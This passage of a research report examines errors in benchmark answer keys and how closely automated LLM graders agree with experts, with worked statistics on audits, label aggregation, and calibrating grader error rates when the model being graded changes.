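Error rates are much higher in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions that academics wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) accepted questions only if leading models failed them, and did not require reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

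Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can solve 90% of the rest. Nearly all the questions with wrong keys remain after filtering, but only a tenth of the others do, so about 17% of the remaining questions have a wrong key.

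Phan and colleagues had experts from leading US research universities review two successive samples of 300 questions, and each question's author could reply. They revised or removed suspect questions after the first round. They estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set, and about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. A disputed answer may still be correct. In several cases one reviewer knew of something, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer the others had doubted.

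Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Among the questions that failed the first check, they judged 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. They judged 67% of the chemistry answers to be valid and the rest to be wrong or uncertain.

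Those figures don't mean that three-quarters of the exam is wrong. In some of the revised questions, only the explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect scores. Many of the uncertain questions come from fields such as the humanities, where the reviewers could not settle the answer.

FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had the highest error rate of the three. In a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, or 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of the problems, but a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve, and some take days, so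 checking one properly takes a lot of expert time.

The three audits used different methods and defined errors differently, but the ordering is plausible because harder questions are harder to check and fewer people are qualified to check them.

Correcting the answer keys changed the models' scores much more than their order. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about nine points on average, but none of the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' table overtook another. The FrontierMath rankings also stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary by the news aggregator Backlist. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to rank models, but it helps less with estimating a grader's error rates, which depend directly on the labels.

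### Inferring the truth from experts who disagree

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the true answers and each labeller's error rates together, using only the disagreements between labellers. Unlike an audit, it doesn't need someone who can recognise the right answer. It was designed for patient records that contain different answers to the same question because different clinicians had asked it, but it also works for crowds.

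For pass-or-fail labels, it works as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess for each output, such as the share of experts who passed it, and treat that share as the probability that the output is correct.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each expert's sensitivity and specificity, and the overall pass rate θ.
3. Recalculate each output's probability of being correct as θA / [θA + (1 − θ)B]. A is the probability that the experts would give these labels to a correct output, and B is the probability that they would give them to an incorrect one.
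4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

It may seem odd that this can work without an answer key. The information comes from who agrees with whom. Suppose half of the outputs are correct and each expert errs equally often on both kinds. Expert A agrees with B on 68% of outputs and with C on 68%, but B and C agree with each other on only 58%. A is probably the best of the three, since A agrees more with each of the others than they do with each other. To get A's accuracy, double each agreement rate and subtract one, which gives 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. Then

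(2 × A's accuracy − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81,

so A is right 95% of the time, assuming A is better than chance. The same calculation gives 70% for B and for C. If A passes an output that B and C both fail, the probability that it is correct is 78%, although a majority vote would fail it.

Like the weighted voting of crowd workers, the method assumes that errors are independent. The result can be badly wrong if B and C make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together. Suppose A is still right 95% of the time and B and C are still right 70% of the time, but B and C now always agree. The calculation then gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 68%, because it counts the errors B and C share as correct answers. The labels alone don't reveal the problem.

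Hard or misleading outputs cause a milder form of the same problem, because they tend to fool many experts at once. Adding several language models to the panel of raters is riskier. If the models share mistakes and outnumber the experts, the inferred "truth" will mostly be what the models agree on.

### Questions with more than one reasonable rating

Dawid and Skene also assume that every output has one true label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating tasks where more than one rating can be correct, which they call indeterminate. For example, a comment may be toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another.

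Labelling forms usually make the rater choose one option. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking for every option the rater considers reasonable, which they call a response set. A forced choice doesn't record whether the rater would also accept another option. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 60 call it harmless. If all 60 think "toxic" would be wrong, only 40 raters accept that label. If 40 of the 60 think either answer is reasonable, 80 raters accept it. The forced choices are identical in both cases.

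A forced choice can also lead a developer to pick the wrong grader. Suppose 30 of 100 comments are ambiguous and people always label those "harmless". One grader identifies the same reasonable answers as people do for all 100 comments, but chooses "toxic" whenever both answers are reasonable, so it agrees with people on 70. Another gets ten of the clear comments wrong but chooses "harmless" for the ambiguous ones, so it agrees on 90. The developer would pick the second grader, although it is worse at identifying reasonable answers. Asking both people and graders for response sets, which list every reasonable answer, would reveal that the first grader is better.

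Guerdan and colleagues tested five older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, on a public set of online comments rated for toxicity. They measured how often each model matched the human raters' decisions to allow or suppress a comment. Assuming that 30% of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the usual measure of agreement and so would be selected as the grader, but it matched the human decisions 55% of the time. Mistral Small, the best model, matched them 84% of the time, so the selected grader did 34% worse.

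The 30% is an assumption, because the dataset contains only forced choices. If nobody who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best of the five, and some of the alternative measures do far worse than the usual one. In that case, a measure that compares the full spread of response sets selects Mistral Small, which matches the human decisions only 6% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of grader can depend on information that forced choices leave out, but not that any one measure is always safer.

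A simple fix is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a grader as three forced-choice ratings.

### Votes, adjudication and keeping every label

When experts disagree, the simplest solution is a majority vote. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. However, the resulting label doesn't show whether the experts were unanimous or split, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

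Adjudication brings in another expert only when the first two disagree. If the third expert is no better than the others, the final labels are exactly as accurate as a three-way vote but need an average of 2.18 labels per output instead of three. The main advantage is that the adjudicator can spend longer on each dispute and look things up. For *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, three annotators with master's-level training labelled each of 384 responses. A senior researcher with a doctorate then settled the disputes, consulting the source paper where necessary.

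Even people with similar training can disagree often. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which a grader had rejected the model's answer, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on 71%. A third review settled the other 56. Reviewing only the disagreements misses questions on which both reviewers made the same mistake, so developers should also send the third reviewer a random sample of the questions on which the first two agreed.

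Once the experts have labelled the outputs, keeping every individual label takes almost no extra work. It lets an analyst run Dawid and Skene's method later, or compare a grader's mistakes on unanimous outputs with those on disputed ones. But a published pass rate or a training reward usually requires a single decision for each output, so somebody still has to choose a cutoff.

Adjudication suits disagreements caused by slips or gaps in knowledge, where a right answer exists and a better-informed person can find it. Where several answers are defensible, an adjudicator only replaces a real disagreement with one person's preference, so keeping the range of labels is better. A trusted set can store the original labels alongside the adjudicated one and the reason for the decision.

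### Letting models point to bad labels

Rechecking every label is expensive, so auditors increasingly start with those that differ from models' answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. In the MMLU audit, when every model's answer differed from the key, the key was nearly always wrong, but this test missed 60% of the errors that MMLU-Redux had already corrected.

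Other automatic checks raise many false alarms. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used a program to find exam questions whose official answer differed between printings. The program flagged 27, but only two were real conflicts. Fourteen depended on figures missing from the text, and nine differed only in spacing or punctuation.

The more serious danger is that the trusted set becomes biased towards the models' answers. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the answer key is wrong on 50. On 20 of those 50, the model gives the same wrong answer as the key and gets credit for it. On the other 30, it disagrees with the key, and in 25 of these cases it is right but loses the point. Its measured score is 84.5%, close to the true 85%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. An auditor who reviews only the disagreements will correct the key on those 30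 questions and miss the other 20. The key is then more accurate, but the measured score rises to 87%, further from the true score.

When models audit the expert labels, any error they leave in place is one they also make. A grader built on a similar model will make it too, so its agreement with the labels will overstate its accuracy.

Reading the models' reasoning can also make reviewers more likely to agree with them. The students in the physics study read an AI-generated preliminary review before classifying each case. That saves time, but a confident and mistaken explanation could persuade both of the reviewers assigned to a question. *From Small to Large* reduced this risk by hiding the other models' answers from the auditor and making it choose its own answer before it rated the key. The auditor was still a language model, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the models whose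 disagreements prompted the audit.

The best protection against a one-sided audit is to also check labels that match the models' answers. *From Small to Large* included in its audit 60 random questions that all twelve of its models had answered correctly, without telling the auditor which they were. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, researchers from different groups reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had solved and 20 that all 21 models had solved. Samples this small can detect only a common problem. If reviewers find no errors in 20 labels that match the models' answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, or about 5% if they find none in 60.

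## What validations against physicians, scientists and other experts found, 2023–2026

Since the MT-Bench study of 2023, researchers have compared automated graders with physicians, examiners, mathematicians and business executives. Most of these validations also report how well the experts agreed with each other. The results vary widely, partly because the experts judged very different things.

### Verdicts on single criteria

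HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, comes with an unusually large set of expert labels. 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against these labels. The model agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%.

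The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and usually only two of them judged each case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Recruiting more consistent physicians would therefore help very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

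Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Developers can fix missing context, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Inspect Evals, a public library of benchmark code, tested three cheaper graders, including GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the same physician labels. Its *HealthBench* page reports no statistically significant difference between them, so the maintainers kept GPT-4o-mini, though they call it outdated.

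Inspect Evals' results still differ from OpenAI's. On a subset limited to the 34 criteria, OpenAI had reported error rates of 8% to 12% for three models, and Inspect Evals measured 19% to 22% for the same models. Inspect Evals used only 250 conversations, and the two versions of the benchmark may differ in more than the grader. Even so, a grader can pass a validation and still give scores that shouldn't be compared with another grader's.

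*PRBench* (2025) applied the same method to high-stakes professional questions. Two experts and three graders checked answers to 101 tasks against a list of criteria. Measured by macro F1, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other (0.801 versus 0.813). Measured by Cohen's kappa, it agreed with them more (0.603 versus 0.589). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower than the experts on both measures.

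PaperBench, which OpenAI built to test whether AI agents can reproduce published AI research, uses rubrics that divide each replication into separate requirements, and a grader passes or fails each one. *PaperBench* (2025) tested five models as graders on partial replications of five papers, which the researchers had graded by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most cost-effective, with an F1 score of 0.83 at $66 per paper.

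The highest agreement is in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks whose grader works as an agent. The grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and the raters agreed with each other on 99.8%. The study describes this as 96.4% of the human level, but the grader disagreed with the raters 19 times as often as they disagreed with each other (3.8% against 0.2%). It wrongly failed some work because it required exact wording where the experts accepted an equivalent. In other cases it read the code of an interactive product without running it.

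### Judging a whole piece of work

For tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts chose the better of two finished pieces of work, such as one by a model and one by a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a model to make the same choices on a set of 220 tasks. *GDPval* (2025) reports that this grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties are rare, chance agreement would be about 50%, so the grader's agreement with experts was about 16 points above chance and the experts' agreement with each other was about 21 points above.

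Executives disagree even more. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions from their own careers, such as how to handle a personnel decision that involves a German works council. Six models answered each question. Two experts independently scored every answer on five general qualities, checked it against a list of requirements and ranked it against the others. This took more than 4,000 hours.

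Orderings based on two experts' scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.35. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 0.48 with a single expert and 0.54 with the average of the experts. Arnal and colleagues attribute the grader's higher correlation to its more widely spread scores, and warn against concluding that it represents the average expert better than a single expert does.

Spreading scores more widely cannot change an ordering, though, except by breaking ties. A simpler explanation is that single experts are noisy. Suppose, using ordinary correlations, that each expert's scores correlate at 0.6 with the shared opinion of all the experts, and that their deviations from it are independent. Two experts then correlate at only 0.36 with each other, while a grader that correlates at 0.8 with the shared opinion correlates at 0.48 with each expert. The results are consistent with a grader that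 orders answers better than a single expert does.

The grader's scale was a bigger problem, because it exaggerated the gap between the best and worst models. On the five general qualities, the grader gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, a gap of 1.82 points. The experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04, a gap of 1.10. On the lists of requirements, the grader was stricter than the experts with every model, by about one percentage point for the best and eleven for the worst. It still ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both measures.

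The grader may be strict on the lists partly because of how Arnal and colleagues chose the questions. Question writers had to rewrite each question or its list until another automated grader marked at least 40% of the requirements as unmet in a model's answers, which took about 30 attempts on average. This favours requirements that automated graders tend to mark as unmet, including some that an expert would mark as met.

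In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated overall score for a business-school case was within ten percentage points of a human's 40% of the time, while two humans' scores were that close 46.7% of the time. But when the annotators reviewed the automated grading, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. People will apparently accept many scores that they would not have given themselves, so a developer who only asks experts to approve a grader's work will overestimate how closely it matches them.

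### Student essays

OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project, compared automated graders with university examiners on 761 psychology essays by 125 students. The essays came from assessments at three British universities between 2022 and 2025, and each already had a formal, moderated mark out of 100. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and combined their marks, weighting each model according to its accuracy.

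The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for marks on a scale. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two markers' marks to the average squared gap if the same marks were paired at random. Because the gaps are squared, a difference of ten points counts four times as much as a difference of five.

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa |
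|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

British degree classes are mostly ten marks wide, so an average gap of five marks is enough to put many essays in the wrong class. OpRaise judged the Cambridge kappa, but not the kappas for the other two universities, to be close to what two human markers would reach. The models, prompts and subject were the same at all three universities, so a university that relied on the Cambridge result could badly overestimate how well the graders would mark its own essays.

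OpRaise's results probably make the models look slightly better than they are, because it tried 27 prompts for each model on a fifth of the essays, chose the best one, and then included those essays in the final figures.

The three graders agreed with each other much better than with the examiners, with a kappa above 0.74 for every pair of graders. Each grader was also consistent when it marked 100 essays again over five days, and GPT-5.4, the least consistent, repeated 84% of its marks exactly. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because the graders shared some faults. All three gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, but length and vocabulary had very little effect on the examiners' marks.

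### Mathematical proofs

Checking a proof's final answer is not enough, because a proof can reach the right conclusion despite a gap in its reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers built IMO-GradingBench, a set of expert-graded solutions to olympiad problems, to test whether graders can find such gaps. They also built ProofAutoGrader, which receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between ProofAutoGrader's scores and those of human experts for 170 of the researchers' own systems.

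That correlation measures how well the grader scores whole systems. Errors on single proofs partly cancel out in a system's average, so the grader's system scores can correlate strongly with the experts' even if it misjudges many proofs. The grader's developers recommend using it alongside human checking when the grade of a particular proof matters.

*Hyperagents* (2026) used an automated search to produce a new grader that sorts olympiad solutions into four grades: "correct", "almost", "partial" and "incorrect". Some of ProofAutoGrader's errors came from pushing many solutions in the middle grades to one end of the scale. It marked 98 of the "almost" solutions as correct and 27 as incorrect. The new grader marked only 70 of the "almost" solutions as correct and was about four points more accurate overall, but it recognised 86% of the correct solutions, compared with 92% for ProofAutoGrader.

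Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made a harder test by inserting subtle errors into correct solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error had to carry a known point deduction under a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition mathematics. Two experts graded the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. Their grades matched on 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other, even when given both the reference solution and the marking scheme.

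Experts have more trouble grading research mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people graded models' answers to 43 research-level questions on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and within one point in 89.6%. Some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know that a theorem cited in the answer existed. An automated grader might well have identified the theorem correctly and been marked wrong for disagreeing with that person.

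### Records of what an agent did

When an AI agent operates a website or a computer, the grader has to judge its trajectory, which is the record of its actions and the screens it saw. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), six experts in web agents labelled trajectories from agents based on four models. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself. When they disagreed, they discussed the case until they agreed on a label.

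Labelling side effects separately matters because an agent can finish its task and still do damage. *CUARewardBench* (2025) counts such a run as a failure, for example when an agent edits the right file but deletes another. Its annotators labelled 272 trajectories by hand, although the tasks already came with scripts that checked the result. The set has 139 successes and 133 failures, so a measured specificity of 0.7 would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

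*OSReward* (2026) collects trajectories from many different agents because a grader in use will have to judge a similar variety. Three people label each trajectory independently, and a further review settles their disagreements. Before labelling, an automatic filter removes runs spoiled by network failures or websites that block bots, so that agents aren't blamed for broken websites. A grader in ordinary use will still see such runs unless its developer filters them out.

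### The results side by side

"Developer" in the table means the people who built the grader also ran the test. "Independent" means someone else ran it, though they may have been choosing a grader for their own benchmark.

| Validation | Experts and items | Measure | Grader's result | Experts with each other | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as reported by Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, 29,511 cases | Macro F1 | 0.71 (GPT-4.1) | About the same | Developer |
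| *PRBench* | Two experts, 101 tasks | Macro F1 | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.81 | Independent |
| *PaperBench* | The researchers, five papers | F1 | 0.83 (o3-mini) | — | Developer |
| *MKA* | Three raters per criterion | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% | Developer |
| *GDPval* | Experts in each occupation, 220 tasks | Agreement | 66% | 71% | Developer |
| Arnal and colleagues | 47 experts, 413 questions | Kendall correlation | 0.48 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.35 | Independent |
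| OpRaise | University examiners, 761 essays | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.33 to 0.61 (three models) | — | Independent |
| *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* | Human experts, 170 systems | Pearson correlation | 0.87 (ProofAutoGrader) | — | Developer |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Two experts, 48 proofs | Quadratic weighted kappa | Below 0.76 (20 models) | 0.76 | Independent |

The measures differ too much to compare scores down a column. For example, an F1 score of 0.83 and a kappa of 0.61 could come from equally good graders. It is safer to compare each grader with the experts in the same row. In those comparisons, graders match or beat a second expert on some tasks and fall short on others.

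### Narrow criteria and overall quality

The test on executive decisions best shows whether narrow questions produce more agreement, because the same experts judged the same answers both ways. Two experts' scores for general quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.29, while the shares of requirements they marked as met had a correlation of 0.52. Narrow questions helped the grader much less. Its Kendall correlation with a single expert rose from 0.48 to 0.51, while the Kendall correlation between two experts rose from 0.35 to 0.43.

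Even a narrow criterion can require a lot of judgement. Physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases, even though each verdict concerned a single criterion. The raters in *MKA* almost never disagreed, probably because most of its criteria describe something that is plainly present or absent. For example, "states the correct total" is easier to agree on than "explains the risks clearly".

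High agreement with experts on individual criteria also doesn't guarantee accurate overall scores. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the grader gets each one wrong 10% of the time, equally often in either direction. The overall score will typically be off by about ten points out of 100. Averaging over many answers removes most of this random error, so the grader may be good enough for comparing models but not for deciding whether a single answer passes.

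Reference answers also help. GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench mathematics questions better when it had its own solutions to refer to. But the olympiad results show that a model with a reference solution and a marking scheme still falls short of the level of two experts when the errors are subtle.

### The middle of the scale and its ends

Automated essay graders seem to be most accurate in the middle of the scale. In the OpRaise study, every model scored essays that examiners had marked at 75 several marks too low, and those marked at 50 several marks too high. On average, the models and examiners agreed at a mark somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s.

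Part of this pattern would appear with two human markers. Suppose marks average 60 and two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6. Essays that get 75 from one examiner will average 69 from the other, because a very high mark is often partly luck, and essays that get 50 will average 54. The automated graders' deviations at high and low marks are therefore not all bias.

The graders' narrow range of marks is harder to excuse, because a second examiner would normally use about as much of the scale as the first. In OpRaise, the spread of each grader's marks was between 0.47 and 0.82 times that of the examiners' marks. The researchers told some versions of the graders how marks were usually distributed and warned them against bunching, but even the best version still bunched its marks in the middle.

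ProofAutoGrader had the opposite fault and graded middling proofs too close to the ends of the scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also exaggerated the differences between models on the executive questions. Graders are therefore not generally most accurate in the middle of the scale. Proofs may draw more extreme grades than essays because a proof either works or does not, while few essays are clearly perfect or worthless.

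A grader that bunches its marks together hides real differences and fails to identify the best and worst work, while one that spreads them too far apart makes small differences look large. A single agreement figure does not reveal either fault, so an expert-labelled set needs enough examples at each level of the scale to show the grader's average error there.

### Why the Texas rescoring gives no error rate

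Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score most of the written answers in its state school tests. Its developers fitted the engine, which is not a generative model like ChatGPT, to thousands of answers that people had scored. School districts can ask for a human to rescore a test, and they did so for 64,489 reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), more than 13,300 scores went up.

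About 21% of the disputed tests got a higher score. Those corrections equal about 0.4% of the more than 3.2 million students tested, but neither percentage is the engine's error rate.

Districts choose which tests to dispute. A request costs $50 if the score does not change, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Northside, a district in the San Antonio area, used its own model to choose 60 tests, and three of them moved up a performance level. Somerset disputed four, and three got higher scores. At Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, 144 of 597 scores changed. These rates depend on how each district chose its tests as well as how well the engine works.

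Let u be the share of all tests that were scored too low, s the share of those that districts dispute, and d the share of all tests disputed. If rescoring finds the errors reliably, then

share of disputed tests raised = s·u / d.

In Texas, the left side is about 0.21 and d is about 0.02, so s·u is about 0.004. If districts disputed every test that was scored too low, such tests made up about 0.4% of the total, but if they disputed only one in ten, the figure is about 4%. The rescoring does not show which estimate is closer.

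Rescoring also does not measure how often the engine scores too high. Districts have little reason to dispute a score that seems too high, and the state does not lower scores on review, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Because scores can only rise, ordinary disagreement between scorers also looks like error by the engine. Suppose two human scorers agree 70% of the time, and each is equally likely to give the higher score when they differ. Rescoring a random set of tests would then raise 15% of the scores, even if humans had scored all of them originally.

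The requests also cannot show whether the engine is worse than a human. Computers had scored 58% of the corrected tests and people had scored 42%. People score only about a quarter of the written answers, so human-scored work was about twice as likely to be corrected. But people may be assigned the harder answers to score, and districts may be more likely to dispute human scores.

Comparing years is also unreliable. In the summer of 2025, scores had changed on 28% of the disputed tests submitted so far, compared with 21% in 2026. Between those dates, Texas began automatically rescoring reading tests that fell within one point of a higher level. Somerset found that this rescoring already covered most of the tests it had planned to dispute, so the remaining tests probably differed from those disputed the year before.

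A separate state review raised the scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams in 2026. It did not test the engine either, because it covered very short typed answers that the engine had not scored (Texas Public Radio, *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, 2026).

To measure the engine's error rate, the state would need people to rescore a random sample of tests without seeing the original scores, and count changes in both directions. A sample of 1,000 tests would measure an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. A second person should also score some of the same tests, to show how much of the difference between the engine's scores and people's scores is ordinary disagreement between people.

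### One grader, one set of outputs

Most of these validations test a grader once, on outputs from the models of the time. The labelled outputs in *PRBench* came only from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The replications in the *PaperBench* test were written from scratch or adapted from the original researchers' code, so they may not resemble the work of the AI agents that the grader later scored.

ProofAutoGrader is an exception, since its developers compared it with experts on two groups of systems. Its correlation with the experts was lower for the 170 internal systems than for 14 public models. The grader may have been less accurate on the internal systems' proofs, or those systems may have been closer to each other in ability, which would lower the correlation even if the grader were equally accurate on both groups. Distinguishing these explanations would require the grader's error rates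 on each group's proofs.

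## Whether errors on the trusted set match errors on the outputs being graded

A grader's error rates can change when a different model attempts the same tasks, even if the grader itself stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* traces one such case to a habit of the model being graded. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, acted as customer-service agents for a shop in τ-bench, a benchmark that checks whether the agent left the shop's database in the right state. By that check, Claude succeeded in 71% of its conversations and GPT-4o in 62%, but the grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 18 points ahead.

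The benchmark's policy forbids agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful ones. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but the grader was prompted to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol, the grader, rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about a third of those cases. It also rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations but never cited the rule. Someone who cares about the policy could fairly agree with the grader. But error rates measured on GPT-4o's conversations would not have shown how the grader would treat Claude's.

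A grader's error rates can also differ between two models because the models solve different tasks. Suppose a grader recognises 95% of correct solutions to easy tasks but only 60% of correct solutions to hard ones. If 10% of a model's correct solutions are to hard tasks, the grader's sensitivity is about 92%. For a stronger model, with 30% of its correct solutions to hard tasks, sensitivity is about 85%, even though the grader is equally likely to recognise a correct solution to any given task from either model.

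### What an old correction does to a new score

Transported calibration corrects one model's score using the grader's error rates on another model's outputs. Its appeal is that scoring a new model requires no new labels.

Let q1, q0 and J describe the grader on the old model's outputs, and let q1′ and q0′ be its sensitivity and specificity on the new model's. If the new model truly passes a share θ′ of its tasks, its raw score is

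p′ = θ′·q1′ + (1 − θ′)(1 − q0′).

With the old error rates, the raw score would have been (1 − q0) + J·θ′. The difference between the two is the differential error:

δ = θ′(q1′ − q1) + (1 − θ′)(q0 − q0′).

It is positive when the grader is more lenient towards the new model. Putting the new raw score and the old error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

(p′ + q0 − 1) / J = (J·θ′ + δ) / J = θ′ + δ/J.

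The corrected score is therefore wrong by δ/J. If the old model's pass rate is known from its own labels, the gap between the two models is wrong by the same amount.

The gap between the raw scores has a different error, δ − (1 − J)·D, where D is the true gap. The second term is the shrinkage of real differences. Transported calibration removes this shrinkage but divides δ by J, which makes δ's contribution to the error larger.

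Suppose the old model passes 40% of its tasks and the new one 50%. The grader's sensitivity is 0.9 on both, but its specificity is 0.7 on the old model's outputs and 0.6 on the new model's, so δ is five points. The raw scores are 54% and 65%. This 11-point gap is close to the true gap of 10 because the grader's extra leniency on the new model's outputs offsets the shrinkage. Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on the old model's outputs gives 40% and 58%, a gap of 18 points.

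With this J of 0.6 and a true gap of ten points, the old correction makes the comparison less accurate if δ is above 1.5 points or below −6 points. If the two models are equally good, it does so for any δ other than zero.

### A test on 35 coding agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li measured δ on 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software issues. All 35 used the same simple agent software with different models or settings. Graders read each issue and the agent's patch, without running any code, and decided whether the patch solved the issue. Tests from the software being fixed supplied the reference labels. Three graders each judged about 8,750 patches across 250 issues. An outage stopped a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, partway through.

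Before reading any of these verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs in which one submission was a newer version or variant of the other. With three graders, this gave 60 comparisons.

| Grader | Failed patches accepted, median agent (range) | Pairs with differential error | Average error of raw comparison | Average error with old version's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8–95%) | 12 of 20 | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
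| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10–90%) | 9 of 20 | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2–69%) | 11 of 20 | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

Differential error was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In simulations of a grader whose errors depended only on the task and on whether the patch worked, the same method detected it in about 1%.

Transported calibration raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. One reason is J's low median, between 0.19 and 0.38 depending on the grader, which meant the correction multiplied every error by about three to five. The correction also multiplies sampling noise, but that does not explain the whole result, because in simulations without differential error it raised the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

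The graders were more lenient towards stronger agents. On the same issues, they accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight submissions built on OpenHands, a different agent system. The cause is unknown. One guess is that a persuasive closing message from the agent sways the grader, but the graders did not see these messages in the main test. When Li added them for a random selection of verdicts, the graders did not accept more failed patches.

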